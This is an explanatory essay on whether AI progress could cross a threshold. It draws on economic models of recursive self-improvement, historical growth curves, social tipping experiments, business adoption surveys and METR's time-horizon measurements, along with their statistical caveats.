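Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, expects weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before the most powerful ones exist. He makes this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so anyone following the economy would notice. Astral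 Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

The formula for neutrons supports part of his view. A feedback loop at 90% of its critical strength already multiplies any outside input by ten, so there should be some warning before the threshold. But the warning comes late. If a loop's strength starts at 50% of critical and rises by 10 percentage points a year, the amplification in successive years is 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and the year after that the loop sustains itself. Any delay in the loop makes the warning later still, because the amplification takes time to build up.

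Yudkowsky doubts that economic output would show even this much, because regulation and slow deployment could keep imperfect systems out of most of the economy until much more powerful ones arrive. He also thinks that steady progress on the right measure can have very uneven effects. Suppose some research ability triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 might produce a minor paper, and going from 67 to 200 might transform society, although the line on a logarithmic plot has the same slope throughout. Christiano's test would then fail without any break in AI progress. The two disagree partly about AI and partly about how quickly the economy responds to it.

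### When AI research speeds up AI research

AI that builds better AI is the only possible threshold on Yudkowsky and Soares's list for which researchers have written down an equivalent of k.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that economists use for innovation in general. Let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. (By one measure, matching the loss of GPT-2, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.) With L for the amount of research labour, the model is

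dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here λ is the benefit of adding researchers, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

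A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up without additional chips or people. Forecasters usually write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles once. Near the threshold, the growth rate changes gradually. A hundredfold rise in A makes the growth rate 2.5 times as high if λ is 0.2 above β, and cuts it to 40% of its starting value if λ is 0.2 below β.

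Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue from past returns to AI research that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI can do all of the research. They also consider two further obstacles, the months it takes to train a new system from scratch and the expensive experiments often needed to test new algorithms. They think there are ways around both, but their argument concerns complete automation, which no company has reached.

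For partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues use a more general quantity, the total elasticity ε. It is the percentage by which the pace of improvement, dA/dt, rises when A rises by 1%, counting every route by which A feeds back into research. They distinguish three cases, all with outside inputs held fixed:

- ε below 1: the growth rate falls as A grows, and progress fizzles out.
- ε exactly 1: growth is exponential.
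- ε above 1: the growth rate rises as A grows, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

Feedback on its own would therefore produce a straight line on a logarithmic plot only if ε were exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The straight lines in AI have another explanation, which is that companies keep adding researchers and chips. Suppose these outside inputs alone raise dA/dt by a steady proportion s each year. The growth rate g of A then changes at a proportional rate of

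s − (1 − ε) · g

and when ε is below 1, it settles at

g = s / (1 − ε)

The same formula applies to a neutron source in a pile below its critical size. With s = 20% a year, A ends up growing at 40% a year if ε is 0.5 and at 100% if ε is 0.8. Both cases give straight lines on a logarithmic plot, and you can't work out ε from either slope without knowing s.

The line does not break when ε passes 1, either. Suppose A is growing at 100% a year. The growth rate itself would be rising by 15% a year at ε = 0.95 and by 25% a year at ε = 1.05. In the first case, it would eventually level off at 400%, while in the second it would keep rising, but a few years of noisy data could easily fail to distinguish the two.

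Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a different model. His equivalent of k is how much a small gain in capability raises the productivity of later research, divided by how much harder it makes the next gain to find. The feedback sustains itself only when this ratio exceeds 1. The speed of research does not enter the ratio, so a company that doubles its spending can move much faster without getting closer to the threshold. A system can also cross the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration. Burtsev therefore rejects using a benchmark's slope to tell which side of the threshold a system is on.

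His model also includes a delay, because a research gain helps only once it is part of a finished successor. So a gain cannot grow by more than his ratio in each development cycle, however fast the research is. With a ratio of 1.2 and a cycle of six months, doubling takes at least 1.9 years. The delay slows growth above the threshold much as late neutrons slowed it in the Chicago pile. Growing difficulty may also push the ratio back below the threshold of 1 until someone finds a new approach.

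Burtsev adds that laboratories can speed up each other's progress, an effect that nobody could detect from inside one company. They learn from each other's results, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 for their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a ratio of 1.1, which is enough to sustain one.

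### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimated this threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. By their calculation, the loop sustains itself if a one-point gain on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them, the researchers estimated that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough".

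On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If that stayed fixed for long enough, growth in human research effort would yield 2.5 times as much progress as it would without AI's help. But it has not stayed fixed, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Engineers' estimates of their own speed-up are also weak evidence, so the 9% could be much too high or much too low.

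Several inputs could hold the loop back even if AI keeps getting better at research. Cunningham and colleagues list human judgement, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. If research needs all of these together, improving only one helps less and less. AI might also get better at optimising algorithms but not at much else, in which case measures of AI research would accelerate while the effects on the wider economy did not.

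Anthropic's figures show how automation can rise steeply while speed increases only modestly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of its AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Yet it found no sustained twofold acceleration. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work it does not lead, so the real gain could be larger. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up is too uncertain to settle the question. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work.

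The share can't be extrapolated for long, because it grew at least 26-fold in six months and another fourfold increase would take it past 100%. Reaching the threshold depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up research. Outsiders cannot yet calculate this, whereas Fermi's team took the corresponding measurement every night. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

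Expectations differ widely, partly because people assume different degrees of automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The simulation describes a hypothetical economy, so it doesn't conflict with the finding, which Halperin co-authored, that today's loops are too weak. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will grow with scale, because adding agents and computing power to a problem brings more loss and repetition. It forecasts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. Zheng and colleagues saw a small example of such repetition in their search experiments,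 where agents that reasoned harder kept testing the same guesses.

The threshold may also matter less than the debate suggests. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a calculation with r = 0.7, which is too low for a runaway loop. In that calculation, full automation of AI research still produced three and a half years' worth of progress in its first year, with no increase in computing power. Similarly, a nuclear pile at k = 0.99 is below the critical threshold but multiplies the neutrons from its source a hundredfold.

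### One growth curve or several

World economic output provides a much longer record of growth with feedback, but economists disagree about whether it contains thresholds. Robin Hanson fitted it with a series of exponentials, one each for foraging, farming and industry, which appear on a logarithmic plot as straight lines joined by bends. Output doubled about every thousand years in most farming societies and has recently doubled about every twenty years. By his estimates, output doubled about nine times during foraging and seven or eight times during farming, and each transition took less time than one doubling at the previous phase's rate.

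Michael Kremer explained the same record with one mechanism. More people have more ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. For most of history, better technology also allowed more people to survive. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, so population follows a hyperbola. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the total elasticity is 2, so the loop was always above the threshold and the model explains the acceleration without transitions. David Roodman later added random shocks to a model of this kind.

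Kremer tested his idea on societies that had been isolated from one another and found that those with larger initial populations had advanced faster. This is better evidence than a good fit to the world total, because it tests the mechanism. But the mechanism doesn't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and the Netherlands rather than in China or India, which had far more people. Roodman's model also underestimates growth after about 1820 and overestimates it after about 1990. Growth has apparently slowed since 1960, and the usual explanation is that richer people began to have fewer children, which broke the feedback loop.

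Hanson's phases are fitted with a sum of exponentials that has about eight adjustable numbers, so a close fit to rough estimates is not surprising. His fit also implies that an industrial economy grows by 12% a year, while countries at the technological frontier have grown by about 3%. Defenders of the phases answer that industry reached countries at different times, which blurs the transition in the world total. If so, the transition should be clear in the country where industry began.

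Britain is therefore the natural test of the theory. According to one reconstruction, its output grew by an average of 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2% a year from then until the early 1900s. Growth was nearer 1% around 1781, however, and did not reach 3% until later in the twentieth century, so the rise looks more gradual than a jump to a new phase. The earlier rate is just as much of a problem for the theory. At 0.6% a year, output doubles in about 115 years, roughly ten times as fast as in a typical farming society, so it is hard to say whether Britain in 1476 had already left the farming phase.

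In an online debate about these figures, a forecaster who had argued for distinct phases dated the British transition from around the English Civil War to the end of the Napoleonic Wars. He had relied on a jump in output per person in the mid-seventeenth century. Total output showed no jump then, and he accepted that the war might have distorted the per-person figures. He conceded that the British data were evidence for a smoother model, such as a hyperbola, and that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

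That was the right concession, but the same country's data fit the hyperbola poorly. British output per person rose from about £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, in constant prices. Its growth rate roughly doubled from the nineteenth century to the twentieth, but under a hyperbola it would have quadrupled. British growth seems to have accelerated over centuries in a way that neither formula fits well. Calling the periods before and after the acceleration phases is only a loose comparison with physics, since nobody has identified a control parameter with a critical value.

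AI Impacts applied Christiano's test to the historical record of world output, looking for a time when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It lists one possible case, between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, when farming was spreading. Estimates of output that far back are close to guesswork, so this case is doubtful.

How much warning a forecaster should expect depends on the model. If growth comes in phases and the next transition resembles the past two, it would become visible less than half a doubling time beforehand, which now means less than ten years. Two cases are very few from which to estimate the timing of a third. If growth follows Kremer's loop, AI that can replace human researchers would restore the link that falling birth rates broke, and growth would start to climb again from its present rate, passing through the intermediate rates that Christiano's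 test is designed to detect.

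## Adoption curves and the point at which a group tips

A single number can describe a chain reaction because neutrons are interchangeable, but people differ in how many others they wait for before adopting something. Waiting is often reasonable, since a fax machine is useless to the only person who owns one, and a strike is safer to join once most colleagues have walked out. When the value of a choice depends on how many others have made it, adoption can have a threshold even while prices and quality change smoothly.

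### One person in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. He imagined a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

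If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

This extreme sensitivity depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let them act with some randomness. If T is a person's threshold and L the share already acting, both in per cent, the person acts with probability

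1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where a larger m means less randomness. At m = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one person acting joins in 45% of the time, so one missing person rarely stops the riot. Most of the unpredictability disappeared from their simulations.

Granovetter's other example doesn't need a gap. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25%, and let F(x) be the share of people with a threshold of x or less. If r(t) is the share acting in round t, then

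r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

He kept the average fixed and varied the spread. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2 points, the final number of rioters climbs gradually to about six. Just above 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100, because there are now enough people with very low thresholds to bring in the rest. In the terms used for magnets, this is a first-order transition with the spread as its control parameter. Applying the equation repeatedly shows how the riot unfolds on either side:

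| Round | Share acting, standard deviation 12 | Share acting, standard deviation 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 4.0% | 14% |
| 17 | 4.0% | 31% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 68% |
| 19 | 4.0% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, growth slows from 1.2 points in the second round to 0.4 in the seventh. A forecaster who saw only those rounds could easily conclude that participation was approaching a ceiling below 10%.

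### The fax machine

Economists find the same kind of threshold in communication networks. Economides and Himmelberg (1994), in *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications*, model buyers who value a machine more when more people own one. In a simplified version of their model, let n be the share of people with a fax machine, and let a machine be worth y · n to a person whose keenness y lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally common. The keenest buy first, so the last buyer has y = 1 − n and will pay at most

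n · (1 − n)

A machine's value to the last buyer is never more than 0.25, which it reaches when half of the people own one. At a price of 0.3, there can be no network. At 0.2, a stable network can include 72% of people, but only if ownership first gets past 28%. Below that share, the last buyers have paid more than their machines are worth to them, and the network shrinks. At a price of 0.1, the share needed falls to 11%. A steady fall in price therefore lowers the critical mass until a small group of enthusiasts can start the network.

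(Economides and Himmelberg use "critical mass" for the smallest network that can last at any price, which is 50% here. They also assume that buyers always manage to coordinate on the largest possible network.)

Some products are useful even to a single owner. If the machine is worth y · (k + d · n), where k is its value without other users and d the value that a complete network adds, the threshold exists only when d is greater than k. A chatbot works well for someone whose colleagues have never tried one, so a threshold in AI adoption would need some other source, such as learning from colleagues or reorganising work around the tool.

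The American fax market grew roughly as the theory suggests. In the early 1980s a machine cost more than $2,000, and demand grew by about 20% a year. The average price fell to about $500 by 1985 and $250 by 1987. Demand accelerated in 1986, then more than doubled in both 1987 and 1988. Demand lagged behind the fall in prices partly because people put off buying while prices are falling fast. To separate this from the network effect, Economides and Himmelberg estimated how demand responded to prices, incomes and the number of machines already in use, and concluded that the network had strongly influenced growth.

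Their evidence for this is thin. They had 14 or 15 yearly observations, and they call their own standard errors "grossly misleading" for so small a sample. They also explain each year's stock of machines partly by the previous year's, and many machines are counted in both years, so the two would move together in any growing market. They did not find a jump either, and when they add time and durable machines to the theory, the sudden start becomes a "continuous but steep increase". The fax market shows how fast a network can grow after a long fall in prices, but it is weak evidence for a threshold.

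### A quarter of the group

A threshold is much easier to establish in an experiment, where researchers can vary the number of early adopters. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people and divided them into ten online groups. In each round, people met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

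In five groups the confederates made up at most 21%, and by the end only 6% of the others, on average, were using the new name. In the other five they made up between 25% and 31%, and a majority adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

The threshold follows from how people remember. Centola and colleagues found that a simple rule predicted 80% of choices: people use whichever name came up more often in roughly their last 12 encounters. Let C be the share of confederates, x the share of the whole group using the new name, and f(x) the probability that the new name leads in a person's last 12 encounters, with a coin toss for ties. A stable state has to satisfy

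x = C + (1 − C) · f(x)

This equation has a solution in which most people keep the old name only when C is below about 24.2%. (The researchers' own simulations put the threshold at 24.3% for large groups.) At C = 21%, the equation implies that 2% of the other members use the new name at any moment, and at 24%, about 7% do. At 25%, nearly all of them eventually switch. If the committed share grew by one percentage point a year, use of the new name among the other members would therefore stay low until the share reached 25%.

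In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola wrote that little happens at 24% and that members of a movement cannot tell how close they are. No group in the experiment had 24%, so the claim about that share is a prediction of the model. The researchers stress that the 25% threshold isn't universal. In their model, a shorter memory lowers it, and attachment to the old convention raises it slightly. Among AI agents, the share needed to tip a group ranged from zero to well over half.

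### One programmer's December

Andrej Karpathy, who previously worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, described what sounds like a tipping point in his own work. In October 2025 he dismissed AI agents, saying "they just don't work." The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and that in December the proportions reversed. He thought the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", and he called the result a phase change in software engineering.

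His figures are round numbers from memory, but there is no reason to doubt that he switched. Gradual improvement in the agents could produce such a switch. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes, and if the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the task by hand. With a success rate of p, using the agent takes 20 + 60 · (1 − p) minutes on average, which is less than an hour once p is above one third. If p rises from 30% to 40%, the expected time falls only from 62 minutes to 56, but the agent becomes the faster choice for every task of that kind. Someone whose tasks are mostly alike would switch almost all of them at once.

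So far this threshold applies only to one person's decision. It could still have some hysteresis. Karpathy admits that he is slowly losing his ability to write code by hand, so he might not return to his old habits if the agents got slightly worse.

Karpathy's claim about the profession is much weaker. He guessed that a double-digit percentage of engineers were going through the same change, and a few engineers at OpenAI and Google gave similar accounts. But people who work on AI or follow it closely are likely to be early adopters. In an August 2026 survey of small-business owners who had taken a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI, but only 19% used AI coding tools and 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Few of those owners are programmers, so the survey doesn't refute his guess, but it shows how different his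 experience was from theirs.

### A jump in the questionnaire

The best record of business adoption in the United States is a survey the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Its chart jumps sharply at almost exactly the time of Karpathy's switch. Figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) imply that about 9.6% of firms used AI in September 2025, after growth of 68% in a year. By mid-November, the published share was 17.3%. At the earlier pace, it would have risen by less than one percentage point in those two months.

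The Bureau had changed the question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) compares the two versions. The survey had asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", but from 17 November it asked about "any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could now answer yes. The pattern across industries fits this explanation. Allen found that the share rose by 159% in manufacturing, where much office work has little to do with making the product, but by only 47% in professional services such as law and consulting.

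A second change had no such effect. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The share went from 24.6% before the change to 24.2% and then 25.0%. The new name did not change the scope of the question, which the 2025 revision had widened.

Between the two changes, the wording stayed the same for 24 surveys, which Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists one by one. Each firm answers every twelve weeks, so an average over six surveys covers the whole sample once and removes much of the noise:

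| Twelve weeks ending | Firms using AI | Rise since previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 points |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 points |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 points |

AI use clearly accelerated, but it did not jump. Growth per period rose from 6% to 10% to 12%, so the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic plot. In May, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) still described use as having "hovered between 17% and 20%". A crowd just above Granovetter's critical spread accelerates in the same way before it tips, but so would independent firms responding to better tools.

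AI use in mid-2026 was close to what firms had expected, which suggests that nothing unusual had happened by then. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' plans with what they did. In late 2025, a little over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Tipping usually takes the people involved by surprise, but this comparison would not reveal tipping that firms had foreseen, because their plans would already have included it.

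### How all three can be right

A switch like Karpathy's does not change the Census figure, which counts firms that used AI at all in the previous two weeks. A firm whose programmers went from doing 20% of their coding with agents to 80% would have been counted both times. The national curve therefore misses increased reliance on AI at firms that already use it.

A profession's average, like a language model's loss, can change smoothly while its parts change abruptly. If every engineer goes from 20% to 80% within a month, but the months in which they do so are spread evenly over two years, the average rises by 2.5 points a month. Karpathy's report, a gradual change among engineers and a smooth national curve are therefore compatible, but none of them shows that a group has tipped.

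The measured adoption rate also depends on whether firms or workers are counted. For late 2025, Allen reports that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be accurate because most firms are small and most people work for large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau's estimate rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. A chart that switched from one measure to another would show a jump even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

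Spending data show a sharper change. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses an index of business spending from the corporate-card company Ramp. The share of businesses in the index that paid for AI rose steadily and had passed half by September 2026. OpenAI's share levelled off late in 2025, while Anthropic's accelerated sharply in early 2026 and became the largest. The timing fits Karpathy's account, which named Anthropic's Claude among the agents that had improved. But the index records only whether a business pays a provider, not how heavily it uses the product, and one provider can overtake another without adoption crossing a threshold.

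### Data that would show tipping

To test for a tipping point among programmers, researchers would need to ask the same programmers every month, in the same words, how much of their code agents write. They would also need to know who works with whom. With data on many teams, they could plot each team's later change in agent use against its current level. If there is a critical mass, use should fall in teams just below it and keep rising in teams just above it. If programmers are only responding to better tools, use should rise in both.

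Timing alone would not show that colleagues influenced one another, because a new model reaches every team at once and can make independent decisions look contagious. An employer could address this by giving agents to a randomly chosen share of each team, from none to half, and then tracking whether the remaining colleagues asked for access. Centola and colleagues varied the share of confederates in their groups for the same reason. A price rise would offer another test. If use fell along the same path it had risen, adoption would show no hysteresis, and the case for a first-order jump would be much weaker.

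## What forecasters can and cannot read from the plots

An employer can experiment on its own teams, but most forecasters have only a published chart to work with. Their usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The trend has been smooth so far.
2. Its causes will persist.
3. The plotted quantity tracks what people care about.
4. So the near future will be more of the same.

METR's time horizons are the best series for testing this argument, because METR publishes its data and its intervals and explains its own mistakes.

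### How smooth the trend has been

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons with a larger set of tasks. The table gives five of the results:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
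| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

In February METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon, as METR corrected it in March, was about 12 hours, roughly 200 times the figure for GPT-4 three years earlier. A straight line on a logarithmic plot fits this growth fairly well, but its slope depends on the starting date:

| Line fitted from | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for one year after Opus 4.5 |
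|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

Each forecast starts from the 320 minutes of Opus 4.5 and applies a different growth rate. After a year, the highest forecast is almost five times the lowest. The series has no obvious jump, but it bends upwards, so a forecaster who expects the trend to continue could choose any of the three rows.

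Part of the bend comes from the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied yearly growth from tenfold to 17-fold. The models had not changed, although METR re-tested only some of them. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets measure slightly different things.

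### The corrections of March 2026

METR estimates a model's chance of completing a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where h is the 50% time horizon and s is the steepness of the curve. In March, METR (2026) explained that its fitting procedure had included a penalty on large values of s, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR has few tasks longer than the strongest models' horizons, so those curves depend mostly on shorter tasks, and a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

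Under this formula, occasional failures on easy tasks also lengthen a model's estimated horizon, because they flatten the whole curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, instead of failing a few, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves give recent models horizons up to 35% shorter.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the length of the others. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for these errors might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR thinks the cut could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

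On a logarithmic axis these corrections are small. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, or four weeks of growth at the fastest of the three rates. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were five hours, it would be more than 80 times the figure for GPT-4. There is therefore strong evidence of very fast growth, but not of its exact shape. In a January post published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors complained that many people overstate its precision.

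### A doubling that would not show

The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of 2.1 doublings. If a sudden change inside the model had doubled its horizon from 320 minutes to 640, the new value would still lie within the interval. At the pace of growth since 2024, a forecaster could not distinguish that doubling from a model arriving three months early.

The interval makes models look harder to compare than they are, though. It shows how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but METR gives successive models mostly the same tasks. Tasks that happen to be easy for one model are probably easy for the next, so comparing models task by task can reveal differences too small to see from the intervals.

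Even so, whether the chart jumped in early 2026 depends on which tasks one counts. The estimated horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released less than three months apart. Excluding the 34 tasks that METR has made public lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, but barely changes the estimates for most other models. Almost all of the difference comes from a handful of research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the difference reflects how noisy the measure is.

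A single task can go from failure to success between one model version and the next. On one of the research-engineering tasks, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A smooth horizon can therefore be an average over many abrupt changes, as a language model's loss can be.

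Even a large jump in AI capabilities in the second half of 2026 could have been hard to see on METR's best-known chart, because METR lacks tasks long enough to measure the newest models reliably. It has none longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and by August it had added no newer model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report from November, found that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

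### A change of slope

The causes of a trend can change without a break in the plotted line. According to Epoch AI, which produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score on the index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the reason by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. Progress had sped up on three of them: the index, METR's horizons and a combination of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fit these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Developers had also begun to use more compute on each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward),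 so the split doesn't isolate a single cause. Forecasters who assumed in early 2024 that the old causes of progress would persist predicted too little of it.

A change of slope is not a phase transition. The horizontal axis of Epoch's chart shows dates instead of a control parameter, and the index was not zero before the change. A sharp corner can also appear when nothing changes sharply, because these charts show only the best model at each date. Suppose that ordinary models double their horizon every seven months, and that a new type of model starts with a quarter of their horizon but doubles it every three months. The new type takes the lead after ten and a half months, and the slope of the record then changes abruptly, even though both types improved steadily throughout. Someone who had plotted the two types separately could have forecast the corner months ahead.

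Forecasters cannot tell from the date of a fitted breakpoint whether the change was sudden. Epoch AI has cautioned that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint suggests.

The slope may have changed again since October 2025. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, based partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on that index grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research.

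The size of the change depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

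Public models don't clearly show a second acceleration. Epoch gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025. GPT-6 Astra, released less than ten months later, scores 166 in Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, also from Epoch. The best score therefore grew by about 15 points a year, much as it had since 2024. But the interval for Gemini's score alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which would allow any rate from about 10 to 18 points a year, so these scores can neither confirm a modest acceleration nor rule it out.

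### A ceiling that models soon passed

Some forecasters expect the line to flatten instead. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, falls on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates around that date were 94 minutes for o3, released in April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the implied ceiling is roughly 200 minutes.

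Ge and colleagues offered this to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a firm forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The paper has since become a position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

Their S-curve had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but they concede that the comparison is unfair. They fitted the S-curve to the horizons, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, and they scored both on the horizons. On that scale, a 10% error on a 170-minute horizon counts more than 2,000 times as much as a 10% error on a 3.5-minute one, so the last few models determine most of the fit.

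METR objects to S-curves for a different reason. Doubling the ceiling of a logistic curve and moving its inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part nearly unchanged. When the original curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the two curves differ by only about 5%. That difference is too small to detect with estimates whose intervals span a factor of four.

The paper's more interesting proposal is that ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying model and one for reasoning. In the paper's fit, the first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024 and the second would reach its own in June 2026. Growth would then level off unless another breakthrough arrived. This proposal resembles Kurzweil's cascade of technologies and reasonably explains how a steady trend can depend on occasional inventions. The paper's proof covers a simpler version, in which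 the slope on a logarithmic plot can only fall as each S-curve flattens. METR's slope has risen since 2024, and the fitted model can reproduce that rise only because its reasoning part switches on partway through.

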